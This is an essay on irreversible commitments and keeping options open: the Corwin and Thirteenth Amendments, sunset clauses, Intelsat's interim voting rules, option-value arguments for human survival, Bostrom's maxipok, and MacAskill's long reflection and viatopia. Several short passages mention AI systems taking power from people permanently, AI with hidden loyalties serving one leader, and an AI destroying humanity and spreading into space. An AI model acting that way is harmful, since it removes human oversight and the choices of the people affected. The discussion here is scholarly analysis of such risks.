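American law before and after the Civil War shows that the merit of a commitment depends largely on what it protects. In early March 1861, after seven slave states had seceded, Congress proposed an amendment, named after Ohio congressman Thomas Corwin, that would have barred any future amendment giving Congress power to abolish or interfere with slavery in a state. In his inaugural address that month, Abraham Lincoln said he had no objection to making this guarantee irrevocable. Its supporters hoped to keep the remaining slave states in the Union. The offer was a commitment in Schelling's sense, meant to reassure people who feared what a later majority might do. Only a few states ratified the amendment, and the war made it moot.

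In December 1865, the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. The table compares these two rules with an older one, which the original Constitution protected from amendment for 20 years.

| Rule | What it closed | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Original constitution, 1787 | Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people | Until 1808; nobody could amend it earlier |
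| Corwin Amendment, 1861, never ratified | No amendment could let Congress abolish slavery in a state | Permanently, by its wording |
| Thirteenth Amendment, 1865 | No state or person could hold people in slavery, except as punishment for a crime | Until an ordinary amendment repeals it |

The Corwin Amendment would have let each state keep or abolish slavery without interference from Congress, so it would have left the states more options than the Thirteenth Amendment, which took that choice away. But the Thirteenth Amendment gave more options to the roughly four million people in slavery, because a state that kept slavery denied them nearly every choice. Someone who defends the Thirteenth Amendment as a way of keeping options open has already decided that an enslaved person's options matter more than a state legislature's. That judgement is correct, but it is a moral judgement, and many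 voters rejected it in 1861.

The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery, could in principle be repealed by another amendment, as the prohibition of alcohol was in 1933. The ban rests on a broad consensus and on the difficulty of passing any amendment, since no clause makes it permanent.

### Rules with an end date

The US Constitution's protection of the slave trade was an early temporary commitment. Congress banned the import of enslaved people from the first day it could, 1 January 1808. The twenty years of protection helped to bring South Carolina and Georgia into the Union. The people whom traders shipped to the United States during those years suffered for the agreement, and the 1808 ban did not free them.

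A sunset clause ends an ordinary law unless the legislature renews it. It reverses the burden that Jefferson complained of, because those who want the law to continue have to act. It can also help to get a law passed, since doubtful members are voting for only a few years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress attached an end date to 16 provisions of the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers of surveillance. Members therefore had to reconsider those provisions, and in 2006 they made 14 of them permanent. The federal ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so the end date settled the matter without a decision.

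The satellite organisation Intelsat is a more successful example. The philosopher William MacAskill uses it to recommend temporary commitments in *How to Make the Future Better*, and *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published both. In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites and wanted a worldwide system quickly, partly to win influence in developing countries before the Soviet Union did. European governments considered building a rival but lacked the technology. In August 1964, the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that gave the Americans 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed them at least 50.5 per cent.

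The Europeans accepted this partly because the treaty promised a renegotiation. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe would have a stronger bargaining position by then. The United States gave up some long-term influence in return for speed and control of the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. In the meantime, important decisions needed votes worth 12.5 per cent beyond the American share, which required some European support.

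The treaty, printed in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), left the voting shares and the American company's role as manager open to change. But it required any later agreement to protect the members' investments, admit every state in the International Telecommunication Union and give all parties a say in general policy. Members were putting up an estimated 200 million dollars and, like the investor facing the ruler, needed to know that a renegotiation would not take it from them. Fixing these terms in advance helped make the renegotiation credible.

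The treaty asked governments to aim for a permanent agreement by 1 January 1970, but the interim terms stayed in force until one replaced them, so it had no sunset clause in the strict sense. This avoided the gap in government that Madison feared, since a network that stopped working whenever diplomats failed to agree would have been useless. But it also gave the party favoured by the interim terms a reason to delay, and according to Forethought, American negotiators did try to prolong them. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management from the American company to Intelsat, with a transition until 1979.

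The promise to renegotiate worked, and it probably helped to bring the Europeans in, though their lack of an alternative must have mattered too. It did less for countries outside the first negotiations. The United States had left developing countries out because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Under the interim terms, all members who joined later could together hold at most 17 per cent of the votes. By the time those terms ended, the satellites were in orbit and the system had been chosen without them.

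### Which rules should expire

Jefferson's proposal that every law expire after 19 years treats all laws alike except the expiry rule itself, so it still involves a judgement about which rules deserve to last. If the expiry rule were an ordinary law, it would expire too, and the next generation could pass permanent laws. To keep the system going, someone has to entrench the expiry rule. MacAskill's "lock-in paradox" similarly concerns the need to fix some arrangements in order to leave others open.

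Holmes's principle is more promising: a constitution makes permanent only what later generations need in order to choose. The German protection of elections fits this principle well, but the principle does not specify who gets to choose. In 1990, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Schleswig-Holstein law that let some foreign residents vote in local elections, because the court read "the people" in the Basic Law as the German people. The same commitment to democracy can require such a law or forbid it, depending on who is entitled to choose.

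Setting the same time limit on every rule would also have had consequences that few people could accept. Under Jefferson's 19-year term, the Thirteenth Amendment would have lapsed in December 1884 unless the country renewed it. If renewal had needed the same majorities as the original amendment, 29 of the 38 states would have had to agree, so any ten could have blocked it. Opponents of Reconstruction governed all eleven states of the former Confederacy. Slavery might not have returned, since each state would have had to legalise it again, but the freedom of four million people and their children would have depended on the votes of their former masters.

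A legislature can reasonably let a rule expire when it expects to learn more, when people can adjust to a change, and when those who would suffer from a lapse have a fair share of the vote on renewal. The rules on satellite voting met the first two conditions, and the ban on slavery did not meet the last two. Applying these conditions requires judgments about whose losses count and how much security people are entitled to, and a slaveholder in 1865 would have disagreed on both.

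## The argument that human survival keeps every later choice open

Human extinction would be irreversible, whereas people can overthrow even a constitution that they are not allowed to amend. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter greatly or most in deciding what to do now, therefore treat survival as the option on which all others depend. Some of them argue that even people who doubt that humanity's future will be good should want humanity to survive, because later generations can better judge its prospects and, if these look bad, change course or even let humanity end.

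### The argument step by step

The best-known version comes from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Applied to extinction, it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People today may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, and so about whether the future will be good.
2. If humanity survives, later people can learn more and act on what they learn.
3. Survivors can still redirect or end humanity's future, but nobody can undo extinction.
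4. Preventing extinction therefore has great value, even for someone who is unsure that the future will be good.

Bostrom supports the first premise by imagining a reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that seemed ideal at the time but turned out to be dismal.

The claim that nobody can undo extinction is almost beyond dispute. Another intelligent species might evolve while the Earth stays habitable, but nobody could bring that about if extinction proved to be a mistake. Rozendal (2019) makes this point in his philosophy master's thesis, *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, but doubts that survivors could always choose extinction later. In an excerpt, *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, he quotes MacAskill's 2014 claim that people will "always have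 the option" of letting humanity die out later or, more realistically, of greatly reducing its numbers. Bostrom more cautiously holds that humanity should ideally have the means to end its own existence, in the unlikely case that long deliberation favoured it, but only once people were wise enough not to use them by mistake.

The argument depends most on its second premise. Bostrom hopes that a future humanity will have far better judgement, more ability to coordinate, more technology and resources, and uncorrupted values. He does not claim that survival alone will bring this about, and warns that a civilisation might discover a dangerous technology before it has the insight and coordination to handle it. For him, keeping options open means moving towards a particular condition. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which will crash if it burns only enough fuel to hover.

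In the dam example, the planner who waits also makes the later decision. When people preserve humanity's options today, they leave the later decisions to strangers who will have their own values and powers.

Bostrom's own conclusion is broader than the fourth step. He says people must prevent every existential catastrophe, in which he includes a future that is dismally and irremediably flawed. His argument therefore never supports preserving a hopeless future, but it also gives no guidance to someone who fears that preventing extinction would make such a future more likely. So Rozendal and other critics ask whether the argument works for extinction alone.

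### Bad futures and the chance of stopping them

Suppose a good future is worth 100, a bad one −100 and extinction 0. A pessimist thinks that if humanity survives, the good future has a 45 per cent chance and the bad one 55 per cent. If nobody can change a bad future, survival has an expected value of 45 − 55 = −10. Let q be the chance that people in a bad future choose to end it and succeed, which brings its value to 0. Survival is then worth −10 + 55q, which is positive if q is above 10/55, or about 0.18. At q = 0.5 it is worth 17.5. A pessimist who expects people to end even one bad future in five should therefore want humanity to survive.

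The calculation assumes that q is the same in every bad future. Critics reply that q is lowest in the worst ones, because people there lack the means or the will to stop. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible), asks why a world would be a dystopia if its inhabitants could reflect carefully, coordinate and act on their conclusions.

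The figures below keep the pessimist's average but divide the bad futures into two kinds.

| Future | Chance | Value if nobody stops it | Chance that people stop it | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 45% | 100 | not applicable | 45 |
| Mildly bad | 45% | −20 | 50% | −4.5 |
| Terrible | 10% | −460 | 1% | −45.5 |

People now stop about 41 per cent of all bad futures, more than twice the 18 per cent that seemed sufficient, yet survival is still worth about −5. Even if they stopped every mildly bad future, which would be 82 per cent of all bad futures, survival would be worth slightly less than zero. Most of the expected loss comes from the terrible futures, so the argument depends on what people could do in those.

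Rozendal gives a general reason to expect q to be low. Option value exists only if future people are able and motivated to change course when the prospects are bad. But a humanity wise, coordinated and powerful enough to do this would rarely have bad prospects. The futures he worries about come from a humanity that is powerful but unwise or divided.

Writers concerned with s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, make the same objection in more detail. In a passage quoted in the essay, Lukas Gloor argues that relying on future generations ensures that people act on a suffering-focused ethics "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when thoughtful and compassionate people are already in charge. He expects most future suffering to come from accidents, after which compassionate people can no longer take control. Anthony DiGiovanni describes two ways this could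 happen. People might settle distant star systems before agreeing on anything, and the distances would make later coordination very hard. Or AI systems might take power from people permanently, and then human reflection would no longer matter.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) support preventing extinction, but they accept the objection in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. The option they consider is not settling space, because they think almost all future beings would live there. They illustrate the value of this option with invented figures for four equally likely cases.

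| Which ethical view is right | Indifferent people control the future | Good people control the future |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness | −100 | −10 |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. If good people discover that the suffering-focused view is right, they stay on Earth, and the −10 becomes 0. The average rises only to −1.25, because the −100 remains. In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate an option value of 0.07, which they call "fairly moderate", on a scale where the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9.

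Options can also do harm. Magnus Vinding, who writes on the ethics of suffering, comments on the essay that option value comes with "option disvalue", such as the option of losing control and causing a worst-case future. If q is 0.2 in the first model, survival is worth 1. But its value becomes negative again if there is also more than about a 1 per cent chance that people who start out in a good future turn it into a bad one. Rozendal adds that a small group might use the means of ending humanity when the future looks very good.

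Another commenter says that the argument works best when the options belong to the person making it. Humanity might reflect carefully and still accept enormous suffering for great goods, or approve of savage punishment. The commenter compares this to machines that aim to turn the universe into paperclips and pause to reflect on whether to make them green or blue, which would not reassure anyone who did not want paperclips.

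None of these critics concludes that people should make extinction more likely. The essay recommends spending some effort on improving the future that survivors would have, instead of relying on them to avoid the worst outcomes. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a 2024 article in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, reaches a similar view about people who are strongly averse to risk, and adds that even if their caution were justified, reducing the dangers humanity faces might be better than ending its history early.

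### Replies to the objection

The objection is strong against someone who fears bad rulers, but weaker against someone who is unsure about ethics. Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw this distinction, and it makes a large difference in the first model. Two people might both value survival at −10 before they consider the option to stop. The first expects decent and clever descendants, but does not know whether it is right to create vast numbers of happy lives if some terrible ones come with them. She expects her descendants to find out and act accordingly, so her q is close to 1 and survival is worth nearly 45 to her. The second has settled ethical views and fears that people indifferent to suffering will take control, so his q is close to zero and survival is still worth about −10 to him.

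Future people may also learn facts that nobody can foresee. Gloor concedes that some risk of great suffering would remain even after long and careful thought, and that later discoveries could change which risks matter most. He concludes that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, but not the top priority for someone who gives the optimistic view only a small chance of being right.

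Survival is worth more if people can repair a bad future than if they can only end it, as in the first model. Ending a bad future raises its value from −100 to 0, while turning it into a good one would raise its value to 100, a gain of 200 instead of 100. Survival would then be worth −10 + 110r, where r is the chance that people succeed in repairing a bad future. This value is positive if r is above about 9 per cent.

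Rozendal is also too quick to treat humanity as a single agent that is either wise or unwise. In 1860 the United States held four million people in slavery. The slaveholders had no will to stop and the enslaved people had little power, but others had the will and the power to end slavery within five years. A very bad society can therefore still contain people who can change it. This is little reassurance about a future in which one regime or AI system has removed every rival, because no such people would have any power left.

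Repair can also come too late for the people who live through the bad period. If a bad future causes a loss of 20 before anyone ends it, survival is worth −10 + 44q, which is positive only if q exceeds about 0.23. The people who suffer that loss will have had no say in the decision to keep the option open.

Survival can be worth defending even if its option value is small. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future people are unlikely to want the very things we would find terrible. Those who do not share our values will mostly want things we find neutral, so a bad future would usually waste resources rather than fill the universe with suffering. If the bad future in the first model were worth −20 instead of −100, survival would be worth 45 − 11 = 34 even without an option to stop. Someone who accepts this view does not need the option value argument, and a pessimist who expects cruel or indifferent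 rulers gets little from it, so it matters most to people between these positions.

They also question whether extinction should count as zero. Another species, extraterrestrials or an AI system might settle the same region of space and treat sentient beings worse than humans would. If there were a 20 per cent chance of a successor whose future was worth −50, extinction would be worth −10, the same as survival with no option to stop. Any q above zero would then favour survival. Pessimists would also have a particular reason to prevent an AI system from destroying humanity, since the system would probably spread into space itself.

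The universe may also already contain suffering that only a surviving humanity could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this a 20 per cent chance, in a calculation based on what they call wild guesses. They assume that, in that case, a quarter of altruistic effort would go to relieving the suffering. They also assume that future people would put 40 times as many resources into altruistic aims as into malicious ones. In expectation, about 5 per cent of these resources would then relieve suffering and 2.5 per cent would cause it. They treat the result as an upper bound. They also argue that much of the work that prevents extinction, such as preparing for pandemics or avoiding nuclear war, prevents lesser catastrophes and promotes cooperation, so a pessimist about the distant future can support it too.

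Bostrom lists grounds for wanting humanity to survive that do not depend on adding up welfare. The philosopher Robert Adams sees the human future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Others may feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, or want their grandchildren to have grandchildren. But someone who wants humanity to continue for these reasons values survival as an outcome, not merely as a way to keep a decision open.

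### Maxipok and its critics

In his paper, Bostrom also argues that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule maxipok. His reason is the number of people who could live in the future. If a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there would be at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of losing those lives by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or a hundred million. The same reasoning led him in 2003 to prefer a safer future to a faster one.

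Maxipok relies heavily on ethical judgments about what counts as a catastrophe, though it can look like a neutral policy of avoiding the worst and leaving the rest to later generations because it does not rank the OK outcomes. Bostrom includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology it could feasibly achieve. By that definition, a peaceful society that chose to stay at a modest technological level for good would be an existential catastrophe. He also suggests that permanently ruling out radical changes to human biology might be one, whereas someone who values human nature as it is might see those changes as the catastrophe. He acknowledges that the concept is partly evaluative.

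Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against maxipok even for people who care mainly about the distant future. In its central example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times. If a future without this government is worth 100 provided humanity survives, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, while maxipok implies accepting it for an expected value of 95.

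The paper's formula divides the effect of any action into two parts. If P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K is the average value of the future when people avoid it, the effect of action x compared with a baseline b is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first part measures the change in risk, and the second measures the change in the quality of the future that remains. In the example they are 0.01 × 100 = 1 and 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a total of −4. Maxipok includes only the first part.

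The goal of keeping options open does not settle the matter either. Extinction would close every option, but it has only a 1 per cent chance here, while the world government would certainly close some. The choice depends on how much those options are worth. On these figures, the government would be the better choice if the risk of extinction were above 5 per cent. The choice also depends on whether the government is permanent. If people could dissolve it once they had a defence against the weapons, much less would be lost.

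Ignoring the second part would be harmless if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy and rejects three defences of it.

The first defence is that any sufficiently good civilisation will keep improving until it is nearly ideal. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who learns what is good but does not care, or who avoids moral arguments for fear that they might change his mind. The example also weakens the option value argument, because that argument also depends on future people discovering what is good and acting on it. People who wanted to keep their present aims could bind themselves in advance, as constitution-makers do, so that later arguments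 would not change those aims.

The second defence is that value has an upper limit, which many futures would come near. A peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people may seem about as good as the future could be. But ten times as many people in agony seems far worse, so badness has no similar limit. If an ordinary utopia is near the upper limit, the worst futures could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good, since there are roughly that many star systems within reach. Even a tiny chance of such a future would then make the expected value of survival negative, which would not support maxipok.

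The third defence is that the best use of resources is perhaps a thousand times better than any other, which makes all other futures close to worthless by comparison. Forethought takes no firm view on this, but replies that different groups may divide the resources among them. Suppose only the group with the right values creates anything of worth, it controls 30 per cent of the resources, and humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. The expected value is then 29.7 out of a possible 100. Raising the group's share by one percentage point adds 0.99, while raising the chance of survival by one point adds only 0.3. The example doesn't show which increase is easier to achieve.

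Maxipok's supporters can reply that only extinction has lasting effects, because empires and ideologies eventually disappear. Forethought answers that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that whoever first settles a star system might be able to defend it permanently. It considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Instead of maxipok, it proposes that we "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur".

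Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, so the world government example does not refute him. It does show that the rule can fail when people survive by giving up their ability to choose. Maxipok leaves the choice among OK outcomes to later people, but some ways of preventing extinction would take that choice away from them. Forethought's replacement requires people today to judge which arrangements are better, so it no longer appears neutral.

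### What the argument requires of future people

Survival has the option value that its defenders claim only if people in a bad future would recognise that it was bad, care enough to change it, and have the power to do so before change became impossible. If these conditions were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of holding, q would be 12.5 per cent, below the pessimist's threshold of 18 per cent. If each had a 60 per cent chance, q would be about 22 per cent, just above the threshold. Good judgement, concern for others and the ability to cooperate probably occur together, which would raise q on average but concentrate these traits in the futures that least need changing.

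Future people would need more than advanced technology to be able to stop space settlement. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that they might have to resist strong economic pressure to settle space, and that a single group that went ahead could undo everyone else's decision not to. Stopping would therefore require either nearly universal agreement or an authority that could enforce the decision, and such an authority could become the bad future that people want to escape.

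The argument also requires future generations to have values that are good by the standards of the person who accepts it. Someone who is unsure of her views and trusts careful thought to improve them can leave the decision to descendants who have thought longer. If her views are settled, she gains only from what those descendants learn about the facts. And if she holds that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, and expects most people to disagree even after long thought, she has reason to fear that future generations will use their freedom to do what she thinks is wrong.

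## The long reflection and viatopia: a society designed to decide later

Some longtermists want humanity to spend a period, perhaps a very long one, improving its judgement before it does anything irreversible, because survival alone does not make later generations wise.

### The original proposal

William MacAskill described this "long reflection" in interviews in 2018, and the philosopher Toby Ord made it the middle stage of his plan for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord's first stage is existential security, in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. People then use the long reflection to work out what is worth pursuing before they try to achieve humanity's potential, for instance by settling other star systems. According to EA Forum's *Long reflection*, supporters have suggested that it could last anywhere from a few centuries to a million years.

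MacAskill begins his case for a long reflection with moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics very seriously, yet he defended slavery. People today are probably making errors just as bad, and a civilisation that spread to the stars now would take those errors with it. In interviews reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years what is of value. He calls it reckless to tell a very capable AI to find out what is right and then do it, even if there is a right answer. The AI could instead supply arguments while people made the judgements, perhaps handing over decisions gradually.

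If humanity could last a billion years, a 10,000-year wait would take up only 0.001% of its future. The reasoning in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* implies that the wait is worthwhile if it makes the rest of the future better by more than that fraction. Ord thinks humanity could wait for as long as millions of years before losing an appreciable share of what it might achieve.

The main drawback, however, is probably the risk of catastrophe during the reflection rather than the lost time. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe in this century at one in six. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving a hundred centuries would be about one in 80 million, which is why he puts security first. Even a risk of one in 1,000 per century would add up to 9.5 per cent over the 10,000 years. The expected loss from catastrophe would be as small as the loss from delay only if the risk fell to about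 one in ten million per century. And if most of the remaining dangers threatened a single planet, staying on Earth to reflect would prolong humanity's exposure to them.

### Viatopia and its rivals

MacAskill generalised the long reflection in January 2026. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The name means "by way of this place". A society can aim for such a state without knowing which future is best, just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still tell that a good education will help. The long reflection is one form that viatopia might take.

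MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it. He objects that every generation has been sure of its ideal, and its descendants have found it obviously wrong. Protopians, to use the futurist Kevin Kelly's term, solve the most urgent problems one at a time, much as Karl Popper recommended with his "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill sees a lot in favour of this, but he thinks superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will need some way to rank them. His example is whether to speed up AI in order to cure diseases and create abundance quickly, or to slow down and invest in wisdom and security.

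Viatopia doesn't settle that example either. His provisional list of a viatopia's features includes material abundance and technological capability, which favour speed, and very low catastrophic risk, which favours delay. Someone still has to decide how to weigh these against each other. A protopian could also pursue every item on the list. The difference is that a viatopian would refuse a quick gain that made a good distant future less likely, a longtermist judgement that a protopian need not share.

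The two ideas also differ in timing. Ord has since said that he meant the long reflection to come before superintelligence, whereas MacAskill presents viatopia as a goal for the transition to superintelligence and for what follows. The order matters to people alive today because, if superintelligence is the main route to a much longer life, as Bostrom assumes in his timing models, they would all die before the end of a long reflection that came first.

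### Four ways to keep options open

MacAskill's earlier essay on improving the future, also for Forethought, proposes four ways to delay events that could force civilisation onto one path. Each keeps some people's options open while closing off options for others.

| Measure | Whose options it keeps | Whose options it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing autocracy | Citizens who may want to replace their government | Rulers who want permanent power, and people who would prefer such a ruler |
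| Delaying space settlement | Later generations, and countries that cannot reach space yet | States, firms and settlers that could go soon |
| Making commitments temporary | Later majorities, and parties that expect to grow stronger | Anyone who needs a lasting guarantee |
| Slowing an intelligence explosion | Governments and publics that need time to respond | Challengers, and patients who need new medicine soon |

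Preventing autocracy is the goal that most plausibly keeps options open for nearly everyone, because an autocrat with loyal AI systems would no longer need soldiers who might refuse an order. MacAskill worries about systems that obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the best tools for planning a coup. He suggests that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, that AI systems refuse to help with coups, and that developers build communication tools that censors cannot easily block. But he also proposes speeding up AI in democracies and holding it back in autocracies, which would deny access to citizens as well as their rulers. He admits that some of these steps could feed an arms race.

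The case for delaying space settlement rests on how much the first arrivals might take. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all others without fighting them. MacAskill proposes bans, mandatory multilateral approval, or rules that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. He would also like new laws to allow travel beyond the solar system only by international agreement or for science. These limits would benefit countries without rockets, but they would take away the exit for groups that want to leave because they have given up on the societies of Earth.

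For temporary commitments, he suggests a new way to measure time. A law could expire after 20 years, as a sunset clause does now, or after AI systems had carried out a set amount of computation, since a few months of very fast progress might change more than 20 ordinary years. But whoever owns the most computers could then bring the expiry date forward. He thinks temporary rules suit questions that people are not yet wise enough to answer, such as what rights to give AI systems. If some of these systems can suffer, temporarily denying them rights would do them irreparable harm, and granting them rights temporarily would leave them dependent on a renewal in which they might have no vote.

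The fourth measure is to slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI have the same aim. MacAskill thinks leaders would want a slowdown. An economy that doubled every six months would grow a thousandfold in five years, and people "currently on top, politically" would not want to gamble their position on a new world order. He offers this as a reason to think a slowdown is feasible. It is a good reason, but it also implies that a slowdown would benefit those already in power.

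One way to slow down is to let a single country or coalition lead by a wide margin, so that it can pause without being overtaken. MacAskill suggests that China might accept an American lead in return for a verified promise of shared power and benefits. He thinks the United States should find this bargain attractive because a certain 80 per cent of a very large pie is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. Both average 80 per cent, so the argument works only for a government that would gain little from the last fifth, and a government set on supremacy might want that fifth more than the rest. MacAskill also sees a strong risk that a single leader would become an autocracy, in which case the fourth measure could defeat the first.

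### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill's list for viatopia includes "preserving optionality", so that many futures remain possible. It also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn viatopia's structures. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he called the underlying problem the lock-in paradox, in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to avoid a more complete lock-in of values.

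He reaches the paradox by asking what would happen if nobody locked in anything. Some cultures grow by conquest, some by attracting immigrants, and some by having more children, and a culture can grow in any of these ways without having better values. Over time, he expects the ideologies that produce the greatest military power to suppress the rest, so leaving everything open would also lead to lock-in, but more slowly. To prevent this, he wants to protect certain forms of free speech and fairly free migration. He would also discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power, and stop any culture from becoming strong enough to dominate the others, if necessary by limiting the population of individual countries.

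These rules can conflict. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, the pseudonymous critic Larks (2022) points out that MacAskill values migration as evidence of which societies people find better. But the United States and its close allies may already be strong enough to conquer the world, so a limit on the size of countries might force them to stop immigration at once, which would remove that evidence. MacAskill compares the limit to competition law. Larks replies that competition law lets a company become a monopoly by having a better product and forbids only unfair methods, so the proper comparison would be a ban on conquest and slavery that left immigration and births alone.

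Stability also makes a flaw in the design hard to repair. Viatopia is supposed to structure debate so that better arguments win over time. If its founders had a mistaken idea of what makes an argument better, a stable structure would keep excluding the arguments that could reveal the mistake. Germany's eternity clause is less rigid, since judges can reinterpret it. A reflection meant to cover the entire world would also leave participants no outside society to compare theirs with.

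In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser asks who would have the authority to set up such arrangements, and complains that MacAskill and his movement act as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. He notes that most of MacAskill's examples of values that lasted for centuries came from conquest, which ought to make people wary of locking in anything. He also thinks MacAskill neglects the institutions that keep societies diverse. China's Hundred Schools of Thought, MacAskill's model of an open period, coincided with the Warring States, when no empire could impose one doctrine. Schliesser doesn't recommend war, but he wants more thought about what prevents empires. MacAskill's later essay, which lists preventing autocracy and balancing power between countries first, partly addresses this last concern but not the complaint about consent.

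In his book, MacAskill adds that if some values are going to be locked in anyway, people should push for values that are open-minded, ecumenical and "morally exploratory". In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), Schliesser objects that MacAskill shows little feeling for people who seriously disagree with him and gives too little importance to conscience. Someone who believes that God has already revealed how to live may be willing to let her neighbours explore, but she would still regard a civilisation committed to permanent exploration as one that had rejected her faith.

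### Does every society want the same things?

MacAskill tries to answer this kind of worry with an analogy to the primary goods in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He proposes "societal primary goods", which are meant to help a society whatever future its people are aiming for. He suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other mutually harmful competition, gains from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He puts optionality on a separate list of conditions that help a society steer towards the best futures. Unlike the first list, this one already assumes that people want to keep looking for a future to aim for.

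Two philosophers challenged Rawls on this point in 1973. In *Rawls on Justice*, Thomas Nagel argued that primary goods are not equally valuable for every idea of a good life. They are more useful to individuals pursuing their own plans than to people who think a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society, such as one in which everyone works together to develop certain higher capacities. Nagel concluded that Rawls had built an individualistic bias into his theory. In *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods*, Adina Schwartz described someone who finds the good life in fulfilling work and thinks that wealth beyond a modest amount would harm her. She would not want to live in a society where people always prefer more wealth, so a theory that assumes more wealth is better for everyone is biased against her idea of a good life.

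Both objections apply to the societal version. A community that wants to live by farming and prayer has no use for abundance or advanced technology, and could lose its younger members to them. But it wants peace and protection from catastrophe, so the case for those is stronger. MacAskill could reply that a rich society is free to live simply. But a society that gives up technology also gives up the means to defend itself against neighbours that keep it, so it is safe only if they agree to leave it alone.

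Rawls first answered his critics in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975) and changed the basis of the theory in later work. By *Political Liberalism*, he no longer based primary goods on a claim about what all rational people happen to want, but on what people need as citizens. He regards citizens as free and equal, able to cooperate on fair terms, and able to form and revise a plan of life. He acknowledged that this is a moral idea, but called it political because it concerns only how citizens treat each other through the state. A devout Catholic can accept that the law should let her change her religion without thinking that her religion is provisional.

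This defence helps Rawls more than it helps MacAskill. Citizens of a Rawlsian society use their share of primary goods to live by their own beliefs now. In a long reflection, people would have to postpone acting on some of their beliefs, possibly for thousands of years, until a consensus formed. Someone who believes humanity has a duty to fill the stars with life could not act on that belief in the meantime, nor could someone who wants a permanent ban on leaving the Earth. Rawls also meant citizens to cooperate without agreeing on the best way to live, whereas viatopia is meant to lead to a near-best future.

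The conditions for good steering look even less neutral. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, observes that recent progress in health, wealth and morals came only after the rise of free speech, free markets, secure property rights, religious tolerance and the rule of law. A liberal can welcome the idea that keeping humanity's options open requires liberal institutions, but a Confucian or a Marxist who disputes this history would see it as a claim that liberalism has already won the debate over how humanity should deliberate.

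### Who would have to wait

Even people who approve of the goal may doubt that the world could become secure before making its major decisions. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) argues that achieving security would require decisions that people are supposed to postpone. To eliminate the risk of nuclear war, for example, the world might need a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill has suggested that people might enhance their minds before reflecting, although whether to do so is one of the main questions they would have to consider. Stocker thinks people may be able to repair some environmental damage, but not reverse changes to human nature or to certain political structures.

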